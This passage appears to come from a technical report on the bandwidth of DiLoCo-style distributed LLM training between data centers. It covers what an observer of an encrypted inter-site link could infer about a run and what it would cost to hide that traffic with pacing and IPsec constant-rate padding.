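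Traffic can still be uneven under the 4/3 guarantee, because even the best possible division may be uneven. If tensors are kept whole, the largest fragment must be at least as large as the largest tensor, which is often the embedding, as in Google's 5- and 9-billion-parameter models.

Suppose the reference model's embedding has 250,000 word pieces with 12,000 numbers for each, or 3 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, the embedding's fragment is 12 gigabits, while the other 99 fragments average 3.9 gigabits. If each fragment takes one step to send, the traffic rises once per interval to 1.2 gigabits per second, three times the mean. An operator who wanted constant-rate padding would have to hold the link at that peak rate for the whole interval.

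The embedding could instead be sent over three steps alongside the regular fragments, which would lower the peak to about 0.8 gigabits per second. Another option is to split the tensor itself. In early tests, Google's team split tensors such as the embedding by columns without hurting quality, but they didn't do this in their final experiments because it was harder to implement and debug.

### The comparison of 198 and 0.84 gigabits per second

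The best-known bandwidth figures for Decoupled DiLoCo come from a chart that Douillard published with Google's announcement. It shows data-parallel training needing 198 gigabits per second across eight data centers and Decoupled DiLoCo needing 0.84. Both figures come from simulation. The simulated model has 5 billion parameters and one-second steps, the data centers form a ring, and the target is to spend 95% of the time computing. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also gives results for other conditions, in gigabits per second:

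| Data centers | Step time | Data-parallel | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 s | 113 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 5 s | 23 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 1 s | 198 | 3.3 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 5 s | 40 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The absolute figures vary about eightfold with the conditions, but the saving is always around 230-fold. Of that, rounding to four bits accounts for a factor of about four. Most of the remaining 60-fold saving comes from exchanging less often, and overlap also helps. Moving from two data centers to eight multiplies the requirement by about 1.75, as the ring formula predicts.

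The 0.84 figure doesn't match the 24-step interval in Google's training experiments. At four bits in a ring of eight, each site sends 5 billion × 4 × 1.75, or 35 gigabits, per interval. Over 24 one-second steps, that averages 1.46 gigabits per second, more than a link of 0.84 gigabits per second could carry. The team doesn't give the simulation's interval, but by calculation the results fit a schedule that sends one of 24 fragments about every four steps, for an interval of nearly 100 steps.

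An operator who copied the training settings would therefore need a link of about 1.5 gigabits per second for this model, which is still less than a hundredth of the data-parallel figure. Putting a run's own numbers into the formulas is safer than scaling the published figure. If the reference run's model were trained at eight sites in a ring, each site would send 700 gigabits every 1,000 seconds, or 0.7 gigabits per second.

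### Other traffic on the link

The formulas cover only the exchange of updates. Other data may cross the same link, and it makes up a larger share of the total when the updates are small. The table gives rough amounts for the reference run under invented but plausible conditions.

| Traffic | Assumption | Mean rate added |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | one site's 1.2-terabyte checkpoint copied across daily | 0.11 Gbps |
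| Logs and monitoring | 10,000 chips each sending a kilobyte per second | 0.08 Gbps |
| Training data | half of 10 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, over 100 days | 0.02 Gbps |
| Progress messages | a few hundred bytes per step | negligible |

Together they come to about 0.2 gigabits per second. That is negligible next to the 160 gigabits per second of data-parallel training, but it increases Streaming DiLoCo's 0.4 gigabits per second by half.

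A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state from which a run can restart. Douillard and colleagues count three 32-bit numbers for each parameter, its value and AdamW's two running averages, so a checkpoint of the reference run takes up 1.2 terabytes, 24 times the size of a full four-bit outer gradient. Sending one over the 400-gigabit link at full speed would take 24 seconds, six times as long as DiLoCo's 16-bit burst. Sending one every 6 hours and 40 minutes would double Streaming DiLoCo's mean traffic.

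In Decoupled DiLoCo, each site and the syncer save their own state to separate directories, so checkpoints cross the link only if the operator stores them at another site or copies them there. A site that rejoins after a long failure needs a copy of the state about as large as a checkpoint.

The operator can choose when to send much of this traffic. They can send the second site's training data before the run starts and copy checkpoints slowly between saves. Spreading a checkpoint copy over a full day adds a steady 0.11 gigabits per second instead of a 24-second burst.

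## Judging what an observer could infer

An operator can calculate a link's traffic from the run's settings, but an observer has to infer the settings from the traffic, and several runs can produce the same traffic. If the reference run used 4-bit DiLoCo, someone on the carrier's path would see 50 gigabytes cross between two gateways in each direction about every 1,000 seconds.

Searches of the research literature found no study that tests what an observer can learn from an encrypted training link between data centers. Judgments about such a link therefore rely on calculations and on studies of traffic in other settings.

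### The closest direct study

Cloud providers have a similar problem with their own customers, who rent GPUs without saying what they will run. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) reconstructed training jobs from network switch records, which give each transfer's start time, duration, size, source and destination, but not its contents. The system first grouped GPUs that exchanged data within the same minute. It found 19 jobs among 2,880 GPUs, and a manual check with the internal teams that ran them confirmed the result.

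It then worked out what each pair of GPUs was doing. GPUs that hold consecutive parts of a model send each other transfers of identical size, while GPUs that average gradients send transfers of varying size. On five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, one minute of records was enough to classify every pair correctly. Each step ends with a run of gradient traffic, so the pauses between those runs showed how long each step took. In a test job, the reconstructed timeline was within 0.3% of the training software's own records.

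Jiang and colleagues didn't need the contents of a transfer, so encrypting them would not have stopped the analysis. A tunnel between gateways would have prevented the grouping and the classification, because both depend on seeing the addresses of individual machines. Step timing depends mainly on when traffic flows, which an observer outside a tunnel can still see.

*NVBleed* (2025) describes an attack that identifies which of several small models is training on a machine. The attacker runs a program on the same machine as the victim's and measures delays on NVLink, the connection between Nvidia's GPUs. This requires access that someone observing traffic on a carrier's network does not have.

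For an encrypted tunnel between sites, the main inferences are:

| Inference | What the observer needs | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Training is under way | a repeating two-way pattern, or knowledge of who owns the sites | other scheduled transfers, level traffic |
| Start and end | continuous watching | training at a single site, pauses |
| Number of sites | a view of the right site's links | rings, relays, shared gateways |
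| Model size | burst volume, precision and exchange pattern | unknown precision, sparse messages |
| Step time and interval | traffic tied to individual steps | one burst per round, irregular steps |
| Outages | a known rhythm | rerouting, planned pauses |

### Recognizing a training run

Training traffic is unusually regular. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), which presents a way to plan optical networks for AI data centers, describes it as bursty but predictable in detail, whereas ordinary cloud traffic is usually smooth and is predictable in outline but random in detail.

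With DiLoCo, an observer would see regular bursts of the same size in both directions, day and night for weeks. A nightly backup is also regular, but it goes mostly one way, and its size varies with how much data has changed. Two-way bursts of constant size are therefore probably better evidence of training than rhythm alone. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), detectors based on power use misclassified all five non-training loads that had a training-like rhythm.

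High volume is weak evidence too, because AI companies move large amounts of data for other reasons. Fierce Network's *AI 'elephant flows' challenge networks, Backblaze data shows* (2026) reports that large cloud companies and AI-focused ones accounted for 36.4% of the traffic at Backblaze, a storage company, in late 2025. Their share fell to 25.5% in the next quarter, possibly because customers had finished loading large datasets.

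Observers who watch many links also face false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 links carry training, and a detector catches all 10 but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags about 60 links, of which only one in six carries training. A flag is much more likely to be correct if the observer already knows that both gateways belong to an AI developer. The operator of such a link may be unable to hide that it trains models there, but could still hide the details of a run.

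### Start and end

In the reference run, the first exchange comes at the end of the first round, nearly 17 minutes after training starts. The delay is longer if the developer begins training at a single site. Douillard and colleagues trained their 2023 model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps before using DiLoCo. At 10 seconds per step, those steps would take almost three days.

An observer may see preparations before the first exchange. If the operator copies the second site's share of the training data there in advance (about 20 terabytes in the reference run), the observer sees a large one-way transfer.

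A missing burst of traffic could mean that the run has finished, crashed or stopped for maintenance. Only after a long gap in traffic can an observer conclude that it has probably finished. The developer may also have moved on to fine-tuning at one site. An observer can still roughly estimate how much computing went into the model by multiplying the run's approximate duration by an outside estimate of the sites' computing power.

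### Counting the sites

A tunnel has two visible ends, so an observer on one path knows of two gateways. Whether the observer can find the others depends on the exchange pattern.

If every site sends directly to every other, an observer can count them all by watching one site's traffic. With a central syncer, an ordinary site normally communicates only with the syncer's host, so the observer has to watch the host to count the sites. In a ring of any length, each site has two neighbors, so counting one site's neighbors doesn't reveal the total.

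An observer can infer little from traffic volume about how many sites are in a ring. Going from 8 sites to 16 raises each site's traffic by 7%, about as much as packet headers and encryption add. To notice the difference, an observer would need to know the model's size, the precision and the packet overhead very accurately.

With gossip, the sites change partners every round, so an observer only gradually learns how many sites there are. If eight sites pair up at random, someone watching one of them would see all seven partners after about 18 rounds on average, or five hours at the reference run's pace.

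The number of gateways may also differ from the number of sites. Two copies of the model behind one gateway look like one site, and a site with two gateways looks like two. A relay hides the real destination.

### Working back to the model's size

The formula for the volume of an exchange, solved for the number of parameters, is

$$N = \frac{S}{b\,f}$$

The observer can measure $S$, the number of bits sent, but has to guess the bits per value $b$ and the factor for the exchange pattern $f$. A burst of 50 gigabytes, or 400 gigabits, between two sites fits all of these models:

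| Encoding | Average bits per parameter | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 25 billion |
| 8-bit | 8 | 50 billion |
| 4-bit | 4 | 100 billion |
| Sparse, sending 12.5% of values | 0.8 | 500 billion |
| Sparse, as in Covenant-72B | 0.22 | 1.8 trillion |

The largest is more than 70 times the size of the smallest. If the sites form a ring of eight, every figure in the last column is 1.75 times too high, so the 4-bit model would have only 57 billion parameters. If the burst carries one of several fragments, the figures are too low.

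Predicting network traffic takes a long calculation even when the settings are known. *The Life of a Token* (2026) starts from a specified model and training configuration, then works through the division of the model among chips and the pattern of exchanges to derive the traffic. An observer doesn't know the configuration, but can narrow the possibilities by assuming that the operator uses a published method or by ruling out models too large for the sites' likely computing power.

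A checkpoint sent over the same link could resolve the ambiguity. With AdamW, a checkpoint normally takes up 96 bits per parameter. For the 100-billion-parameter model, that makes it 24 times the size of the burst, and dividing 96 by 24 gives the 4-bit precision. For a 25-billion-parameter model sent at 16 bits, the checkpoint would be 300 gigabytes, only six times the size of the burst. One checkpoint may be enough if the observer correctly guesses what it is. The copy sent to a rejoining site in Decoupled DiLoCo could give the same clue.

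A correct parameter count still doesn't show how much computing the model needs. A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek v3 produces the same volume of traffic as a model of equal size that uses all its parameters for every token, but it needs much less computing per token.

An observer's inferences also depend on its measuring equipment. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster used by one language-model developer, found that switch counters combined the traffic of all jobs, so a second job inflated the readings for the one under study. The cluster recorded measurements once a minute, which smoothed out bursts shorter than a second.

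On the reference run's 400-gigabit link, a one-second burst would appear in one-minute readings as an average of 6.7 gigabits per second. The observer could not see the burst's peak or length but could still estimate its volume by subtracting the usual level of other traffic. If logs, checkpoints and other data add a steady 0.2 gigabits per second, they make up about 3% of the total for that minute. If the operator instead sent the updates as a steady stream of 0.4 gigabits per second, the other data would make up a third of the total, and an observer who could not separate it from the updates would overestimate their volume by half.

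### Step time and interval

From bursts 1,000 seconds apart, an observer can infer only the product of the step time and the synchronization interval. The run could be taking 100 steps of 10 seconds, 500 steps of 2 seconds or 50 steps of 20 seconds between bursts. The observer needs traffic tied to individual steps to separate the two numbers.

An observer can infer the step time and $H$ from fragments. If the reference run sends 100 fragments at full link speed, one crosses every 10 seconds, which gives the step time. If one fragment is much larger than the others, for example because it contains the embedding, it stands out once per interval. The observer counts 99 smaller bursts between the large ones and concludes that $H$ is 100. Adding up the traffic in one full cycle then gives the volume for the whole model.

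An observer may be able to infer the step time even when some steps send nothing. With 36 fragments sent over 100 ten-second steps, the bursts come two or three steps apart, leaving gaps of 20 or 30 seconds. Ten seconds is the longest step time that divides both gaps evenly.

Step times vary more in real training. *Holmes*, which presents a system for finding the causes of slow steps, reports measurements from tens of thousands of GPUs in which some steps took more than twice as long as normal. A single gap between fragments can therefore mislead an observer, but the median gap over a day probably won't. In plain DiLoCo, a step that takes twice as long as normal lengthens the interval between bursts by only 1%.

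### Progress messages

An operator can pace the fragments into a steady stream, with no gaps to measure. Decoupled DiLoCo may still reveal the step time, because each site sends the syncer a progress message after every inner step, and these messages cross the link if the syncer runs at another site.

A progress message is a few hundred bytes, while the packets that carry fragments are mostly full, at about 1,500 bytes. An ordinary tunnel doesn't hide this difference, so an observer could look for short packets that recur every 10 seconds. Each site sends these messages at its own pace, so if the second site took 12 seconds per step, its messages would come 12 seconds apart and the observer could tell that it was slower.

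Other short packets make the search harder. The receiving site sends short acknowledgments for the data it receives, and monitoring may add many more short packets. If 10,000 chips each sent a separate report every second, 100,000 reports would cross the link for every progress message. An observer might still find the messages' regular timing by testing many possible periods against hours of traffic, but nobody appears to have tried this. Constant-rate padding would hide the messages if the operator sent them inside the padded stream.

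### Outages

Once an observer knows when a training run usually sends traffic, missing traffic suggests a failure. Operators look for the same sign in their own clusters. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system called MegaScale that treats a sudden drop in traffic between machines as a sign of hidden errors, although engineers still have to find the cause by hand.

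Inside a data center, regular traffic makes even small faults visible. In preliminary tests, *FlowPulse* (2025) checked for small departures from the expected pattern and identified a single link with a 1.5% corruption rate in a network with 32 edge switches. In *SkeletonHunter*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025) report locating network failures with 95.7% accuracy. Both systems monitor the inside of the network, where they can compare many paths.

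An observer on one link has much less to compare. With plain DiLoCo, the reference link is normally silent for 999 of every 1,000 seconds, so the observer can detect a failure only when the next burst is overdue. If that burst arrives 200 seconds late, the run probably lost about 200 seconds of training. If the sites instead send a fragment at every step, the observer can notice a stoppage within a step or two.

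In Decoupled DiLoCo, the observer may also be able to tell which site failed, because a stalled site stops sending its fragments and progress messages while the others continue. In synchronous methods, a failure at either end soon stops traffic in both directions.

An observer cannot easily tell what caused a gap in traffic, because maintenance, a crash and a change of settings can all look the same. The operator may also have moved the traffic to another carrier's fiber, in which case training continues but the observer cannot see it.

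### When message length depends on content

A full 4-bit update for 100 billion parameters takes 50 gigabytes whatever its values are, so an observer cannot infer anything from the size about what the site learned in that round.

Variable-length messages can leak information about their contents, as research on chatbots shows. *NetEcho* (2025) explains that a chatbot streaming its answer sends each token, or small group of tokens, in its own encrypted record. An observer can infer the lengths of the tokens from the lengths of the records. According to *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), researchers have used such lengths to reconstruct parts of answers and infer their topics.

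Compressed model updates could leak information in a similar way, though probably much less. SparseLoCo's position codes vary in length, so its messages do too. For the reference run at 12.5% density, a message is about 10 gigabytes. If the positions were random, its length would vary by a few tens of kilobytes at most. Real positions may cluster in certain parts of the model, and a 0.1% change in the average length of a position code would change the message's length by about 7 megabytes.

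An observer might have trouble measuring a message's exact length. A 10-gigabyte message takes a fifth of a second on the reference link, and other traffic at 0.2 gigabits per second would add 5 megabytes to the measurement in that time. One length per round also contains far less information than a chatbot's stream of token lengths. It might show that the developer had changed the step size or the training data, but nobody appears to have tested this.

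General-purpose compression carries the same risk, because the compressed size depends on how the values are distributed. An operator can avoid this and still send sparse messages by using fixed-length codes, as Covenant-72B's format appears to do. The format uses 14 bits per value, which is enough for a two-bit value and a 12-bit position within a block of 4,096, and the total is the same every time.

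### What the federated-learning studies found

Three studies from overlapping teams tested whether encrypted traffic reveals what kind of model is training. Like DiLoCo, federated learning has devices train separately and then exchange updates, but its models are usually much smaller.

*Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* reports the simplest test, which was to use traffic to tell convolutional networks (mostly used for images) from recurrent networks (an older design for sequences). The researchers ran the server and all the clients on one PC and recorded the traffic between them. They trained three classifiers on the packet sizes, directions and timing in 16 recordings, then tested them on another 23. One classifier labeled all 23 correctly, and the other two each made one mistake.

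A perfect score on only 23 test recordings is consistent with a true accuracy as low as 88%. One kind of network also trained on images and the other on sunspot records, so the classifiers may have relied partly on differences between the tasks. The researchers say their small dataset probably led to overfitting, meaning that the classifiers learned peculiarities of these recordings.

In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) moved the experiment to a real Wi-Fi network with three different client devices and an observer at the access point. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of cases found, and has a maximum of 1. FLARE scored 0.98 to 0.99 when its training data included every type of model in the test, and 0.88 to 0.91 when the test included new types. It was less reliable at distinguishing models within the same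 family.

On tests with unfamiliar models, coarse summary statistics such as packets per second scored 0.80 to 0.93 on their own, while finer details such as the distribution of packet lengths scored 0.51 to 0.72. A tunnel that makes all packets the same size would hide packet lengths but leave the sending rate visible. FLARE worked best with about four to seven minutes of traffic, because longer recordings blended several rounds and idle periods.

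An attacker could also use the result to slow training. When the researchers cut one client's bandwidth to a third of what it needed, a convolutional model took 109% longer to train. When they misidentified the model as recurrent and set the limit accordingly, training took only 0.1% longer.

*FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) tested an observer who could not see packets. A 5G base station broadcasts unencrypted scheduling messages that set when each device sends data and how much. The researchers collected these messages for three clients and tested transformers, the design behind today's language models, as well as the two earlier model families. FLINT identified the model family from five minutes of messages with an average F1 score of 0.930.

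Volume can be ambiguous here too, because different model families may have similar numbers of parameters. FLINT therefore also uses timing. Features that combine the timing of the rounds with the amount of data sent in each scored 0.909 on their own. When the researchers compressed each update where possible and padded it to a fixed size of 5 or 10 megabytes, FLINT still identified 79.8% of samples, though results varied widely and it failed on every convolutional model padded to 5 megabytes.

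FLINT was much worse at recognizing traffic from outside the three families. It rejected only 11.1% of those samples and assigned the rest to one of the three. On a real network, where most traffic isn't from training, that would produce many false identifications.

### Why these results don't settle the case

An observer of a link between AI data centers can usually assume that the model is a transformer. It would be more useful to know how large the model is, how often the sites synchronize and whether the run is having problems, but none of the three studies tested whether an observer could infer these.

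The time scales differ too. In FLINT's tests, an undisturbed round took 44 seconds for a convolutional model and 26 for a recurrent one, so a five-minute recording covered several rounds. A five-minute recording of the reference run with plain DiLoCo would usually contain no burst. The studies' observers could also separate the traffic of individual clients, which a tunnel prevents. They trained their classifiers on labeled examples from the same test network, but few outsiders could get labeled traffic from a frontier training run.

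Other differences favor the observer. A link between data centers may carry little besides training traffic, and a run lasts for weeks instead of minutes. Because the messages have a fixed size, the observer can also measure directly, without a classifier. The studies show that encryption leaves useful patterns visible and that padding updates to a fixed size may not hide them, but their accuracy figures don't apply here.

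### Whether sending less reveals less

Low-communication training should be easier to hide among other traffic because it sends less data. How much easier depends on what else uses the tunnel, since the observer can already separate traffic between these two gateways from everything else on the carrier's fiber.

Suppose the tunnel also carries 20 gigabits per second of ordinary company traffic, which varies by about 2 gigabits per second from minute to minute. Data-parallel training adds 160 gigabits per second, which is obvious. A 4-bit DiLoCo burst raises about one reading in 17 by 6.7 gigabits per second, more than three times the usual variation. A level stream adds only 0.4 gigabits per second, a fifth of the usual variation, and has no repeating pattern to detect.

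Synchronizing rarely also gives the observer fewer samples, 86 bursts a day instead of 8,640 steps. But the bursts are isolated, so they are easier to count and measure, and a few days are enough for good averages. If the time between bursts varies by 20 seconds, the observer can estimate the average to within about 2 seconds after one day.

Plain DiLoCo therefore conceals little despite its low traffic volume. A stream sent at a steady rate can blend into the other traffic in a busy tunnel, but if the tunnel carries nothing else, an observer can still measure the stream's rate and see when it starts and stops.

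## Choosing padding and working out its cost

Constant-rate padding has to match a link's peak rate, so an operator can avoid most of the overhead by lowering the peak first. The sensible order is to spread the transfers over the available time, make the messages equal in size, and then fill the remaining gaps with dummy data.

### Pacing and equal messages

Pacing adds no data. It caps the sending rate so that a transfer takes as long as training allows. For the reference run with 100 fragments and 4-bit values, the cap is 0.4 gigabits per second.

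Unequal messages raise the peak again, and padding small messages to the size of the largest can add a lot of traffic. If the reference model's 12-gigabit embedding stays in one piece, padding the other 99 fragments to match it triples the volume, from 400 gigabits per interval to 1,200. Splitting the embedding into three pieces avoids nearly all of this increase. Sparse messages are easier to equalize because their lengths probably vary by only a few megabytes. Rounding a 10-gigabyte message up to the next 100 megabytes adds at most 1%.

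After these two steps, the traffic is level while training runs smoothly, but a stalled site still leaves a gap, and short progress messages still stand out among full packets. Constant-rate padding hides both the gaps and the short messages.

### What IPsec provides

IPsec encrypts packets using the Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP) format. *RFC 4303* (Kent, 2005), the internet standard for ESP, gives a gateway two ways to disguise traffic. The gateway can lengthen a packet by adding padding after the contents, and it can send dummy packets that the receiving gateway throws away. The mark that identifies a dummy packet is encrypted, so an observer can't pick the dummies out.

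Kent calls a constant rate the most secure use of dummy packets but doubts that it is practical in many settings, because reserving a fixed rate for each tunnel takes capacity from the site's other traffic. Two sites joined by a single tunnel mostly avoid this problem, but eight sites using gossip do not. Each site exchanges data with one partner per round, and to hide which one, it would have to keep tunnels to all seven others running at full rate, with six carrying only dummy data.

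The method in *RFC 4303* also wastes space, because each outer packet carries at most one original packet. On a path that accepts packets of up to 1,500 bytes, a 40-byte acknowledgment occupies a full-size packet. A 1,500-byte packet needs two, because the encryption headers make it too large for one. This splitting alone could double the volume of bulk traffic, unless the machines send slightly smaller packets.

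Hopps's *RFC 9347* removes this waste. The operator chooses a bandwidth and a packet size, and the bandwidth divided by the packet size gives the packet rate. A tunnel of 0.5 gigabits per second with 1,500-byte packets sends about 41,700 packets per second, or one every 24 microseconds. The gateway splits and combines the waiting traffic to fit these packets and adds padding only when nothing is waiting.

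In Hopps's example, packets of 750, 750, 60, 240 and 3,000 bytes are waiting, and each outer packet has room for 1,400 bytes. The first outer packet carries the first 750-byte packet and 650 bytes of the second. The second carries the remaining 100 bytes, both small packets and the first 1,000 bytes of the large one. The third carries the next 1,400 bytes of the large packet, and the fourth carries its last 600 bytes and 800 bytes of padding. A field in each outer packet shows where the next original packet begins, so the receiver can find its place again after a loss.

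The headers take up 58 bytes of each outer packet. This overhead equals 4% of the traffic carried inside if the outer packets are 1,500 bytes, or 0.65% if the path allows 9,000-byte packets.

### The cost for the reference run

The overhead of constant-rate padding is

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{\text{padded rate}}{\text{mean rate}} - 1$$

If the operator pads to the link's peak rate, the ratio of padding to real traffic is the peak-to-mean ratio minus 1. The table shows this overhead for the reference run, excluding headers. Rates are in gigabits per second in each direction.

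| Method | Mean rate | Padded rate | Dummy data | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, 16-bit | 160 | 400 | 240 | 150% |
| DiLoCo, 16-bit | 1.6 | 400 | 398.4 | 24,900% |
| DiLoCo, 4-bit | 0.4 | 400 | 399.6 | 99,900% |
| Streaming, 4-bit, paced | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 25% |

Rounding DiLoCo's values to four bits increases the padding overhead, because the run sends less real data but still sends it in bursts at full link speed.

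Neither low volume nor a level schedule saves much on its own. The next table shows the total rate of a padded link under each combination, in gigabits per second. Rates in the level column are set 25% above the mean.

| | Bursts at link speed | Level schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, 16-bit | 400 | 200 |
| DiLoCo or Streaming DiLoCo, 4-bit | 400 | 0.5 |

Cutting the volume of traffic and leveling it reduces the padded rate by a factor of 800. Cutting the volume alone doesn't reduce the padded rate if the bursts remain. Leveling the traffic of data-parallel training would only halve the rate, and ordinary data-parallel training can't spread a transfer over the whole step.

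The same percentage overhead can mean very different amounts of dummy data. An operator who ran the streaming version through a 1-gigabit tunnel would have the same 150% overhead as data-parallel training on the full link, but would send 0.6 gigabits per second of dummy data instead of 240.

An operator who can't use fragments has another option, which is to send plain DiLoCo's updates through a slow tunnel and let the chips wait. The tunnel then carries dummy data exactly when the chips are computing, so the overhead depends only on the share of time they compute, $U$:

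$$\text{overhead} = \frac{U}{1-U}$$

For the reference run with 4-bit values:

| Tunnel | Chips idle | Dummy data | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 Gbps | 1% | 39.6 Gbps | 10,000% |
| 4 Gbps | 9% | 3.6 Gbps | 1,000% |
| 0.5 Gbps | 44% | 0.3 Gbps | 125% |

Idle chips will usually cost far more than bandwidth, so this is a poor substitute for fragments and overlap.

The cost of the dummy data depends on the contract. On a link leased at a flat price, it costs nothing extra until the operator wants the capacity for something else. If the carrier charges by volume, padding plain DiLoCo to 400 gigabits per second would multiply the bill by hundreds. The gateways also have to encrypt about 33 million packets per second, continuously, to fill a 400-gigabit link with 1,500-byte packets. A 0.5-gigabit tunnel needs an eight-hundredth of that rate. Searches found no published prices for gateways that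 pad at 400 gigabits per second.

### Whether training tolerates the delay

Pacing makes every update arrive later. Douillard and colleagues recommend an overlap of at most five steps, which gives each fragment up to 50 seconds in the reference run. After packet headers, a tunnel of 0.5 gigabits per second delivers about 0.47 gigabits per second of updates. By calculation, the delays are:

| How the model is divided | Longest delay | Overlap needed |
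|---|---|---|
| 100 equal fragments | 9 s | 1 step |
| 36 equal fragments | 27 s | 3 steps |
| 12-gigabit embedding and 99 smaller fragments | 26 s | 3 steps |

With 36 fragments, one is sometimes due to be sent before the previous one has finished, so it has to queue. The embedding causes a longer queue, which clears in about two minutes, but no fragment behind it waits longer than the embedding itself. Sending the embedding in a single step would need 1.2 gigabits per second, and the three-step overlap also lets the operator pad to less than half that rate.

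All three cases are within the recommended limit. The evidence for overlaps longer than one step comes mainly from small models, so an operator should test the chosen overlap on a larger model before fixing the tunnel's rate.

In Decoupled DiLoCo, pacing leaves less time for the grace window. If the sites share the syncer's work and exchange 4-bit outer gradients, synchronizing a fragment through the 0.5-gigabit tunnel takes about 9 seconds. That leaves 6 seconds for late sites, as in the earlier grace-window example. At full link speed, synchronization takes almost no time, and the window could last 10 seconds, the one-step maximum in the experiments in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A faster tunnel would restore the time but require more dummy data.

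Douillard and colleagues mention sending a constant stream of randomly chosen parameters. This would remove the need to schedule fragments, but the stream would still stop whenever a site stopped, so it would need padding too.

### Why partial padding can fail

Some alternatives to constant-rate padding use less bandwidth, such as filling packets to full size, adding random amounts of data or sending occasional dummy bursts. The best evidence on these measures comes from research on website fingerprinting, in which an observer tries to identify the page someone is visiting through an encrypted tunnel.

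*Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You* (Dyer, Coull and colleagues, 2012) tested nine countermeasures against seven classifiers. The countermeasures included random padding, padding every packet to the maximum size, and altering packet lengths to resemble those of a different page. The simulated attacker knew the list of possible pages and had 16 recorded visits to each for training. Against every countermeasure, the two best classifiers picked the right page out of 128 more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing.

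Most of the countermeasures disguised packet lengths, but packet lengths mattered less than the designers had assumed. In earlier work, filling packets to full size had cut one attack's accuracy from 98% to 7%, but that attack used little besides packet lengths. Dyer and colleagues built a classifier that used only the total bytes sent in each direction. Even against the countermeasure that worked best against it, this classifier told two pages apart 98% of the time and identified one page among 128 in 41% of cases. Filling packets to full size also increased traffic by 58% to 81%.

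The researchers then tried sending fixed-size packets at fixed intervals. Attacks still identified 27% of pages in a set of 128 when the total duration and volume of a visit remained visible. Reducing this to 5% required more than 400% extra traffic, because short visits had to continue with dummy data until they resembled long ones.

The accuracy figures don't carry over to a training link, because an observer there has no list of 128 known runs or labeled recordings of them. Dyer and colleagues also leave out complications that would make real attacks harder, such as cached pages and sites outside the attacker's list. They suggest that countermeasures may work very well for some other kinds of traffic, such as internet phone calls. A paced training stream is probably closer to a phone call than to a page visit, since it is already steady and lasts a long time.

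The weakness they found carries over, because an observer can still recover an update's total volume when padding only changes its packets. Suppose an operator added a random amount of up to 10% to each of 4-bit DiLoCo's 50-gigabyte bursts. The run produces 86 bursts a day, and the smallest would on average be only about 0.1% larger than the real update. An observer who took the smallest burst as the estimate would know the volume almost exactly after one day.

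Dummy bursts are more promising but untested. *RFC 4303* allows an operator to shape traffic to a chosen pattern, and sending nine dummy bursts for every real one would make the traffic repeat every 100 seconds instead of every 1,000. This would add 3.6 gigabits per second of dummy data, far less than filling the link would. It would hide the synchronization interval but not the size of the update. The interval would still show if the dummy bursts came exactly on time while the real ones varied with training speed.

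### What constant-rate padding leaves visible

If the operator turns the padding on when a run starts and off when it ends, the padding reveals the run's dates, so the tunnel has to send traffic all year. At 0.5 gigabits per second this is affordable, since a year of continuous traffic comes to about 2 petabytes in each direction, which a full 400-gigabit link sends in 11 hours.

The tunnel's rate also reveals an upper limit on the traffic inside. An observer who sees a constant 0.5 gigabits per second knows that the updates average less than that, and may guess that the margin is small. Changing the rate for each run would reveal a new limit each time. Using the same generous rate for every run avoids this. A permanent 1-gigabit-per-second tunnel, for example, would fit many different models and schedules.

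**Network congestion.** A tunnel that holds its rate regardless of congestion can crowd out other traffic. Hopps therefore restricts the fixed-rate mode to paths over which the user has full administrative control. Private fiber qualifies. A carrier circuit with reserved capacity would serve the purpose of the rule, though it arguably doesn't meet the wording. On the public internet the operator has to use the other mode, in which the tunnel slows down when packets are lost. For low loss, the formula that Hopps suggests for the packet rate $X$ is approximately

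$$X \approx \frac{1}{R\sqrt{2p/3}}$$

where $R$ is the round-trip time and $p$ is the rate of loss events per packet. Over 1,000 kilometers, the round trip takes about 10 milliseconds. To hold 0.5 gigabits per second with 1,500-byte packets, the tunnel can tolerate at most one loss event per 116,000 packets. Over 3,000 kilometers, the limit is about one in a million. With more loss than that, the tunnel slows down and the observer can see it.

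Hopps acknowledges that this changing rate isn't private but considers it harmless as long as the traffic inside the tunnel doesn't influence the congestion. An operator could break that condition by sending checkpoints over the same path outside the tunnel. Each checkpoint might then slow the tunnel, and the observer would see when it slowed.

If the training software resends lost data inside the tunnel, the repeated packets replace padding, so the outside rate doesn't change. The observer can see retransmissions if the operator relies on pacing alone or runs the tunnel over TCP, which resends lost packets automatically. Hopps describes TCP as a last resort for IPsec.

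**Outages.** When a site crashes but its gateway keeps running, the gateway sends dummy data and the observer sees nothing unusual. Pacing lacks this advantage, which requires a gateway that doesn't depend on the training software. A cut cable or a failed gateway still stops the stream. Hopps recommends a circuit breaker that shuts the tunnel down after persistent packet loss, and an observer would notice that shutdown too.

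Moving the traffic to another cable doesn't fully conceal an outage either. ESP sends its packet sequence numbers unencrypted, and Hopps's format requires them to rise by exactly one with each packet. If the same tunnel later returns to the first cable, an observer there can tell from the gap in the numbers how many packets the gateway sent in between. If an operator splits one tunnel across two cables, an observer on either cable can work out the total in the same way.

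Padding doesn't hide the gateways' addresses. Hiding which two sites are connected would require relays, and every relay would have to carry traffic at the full padded rate. *RFC 4303* treats such relay systems as outside its scope.

A few settings can also leak information. Hopps advises against copying priority labels from the original packets to the outer ones, since the labels could show when different kinds of traffic are flowing. The bits that routers use to signal congestion should also be off by default, because IPsec doesn't protect them.

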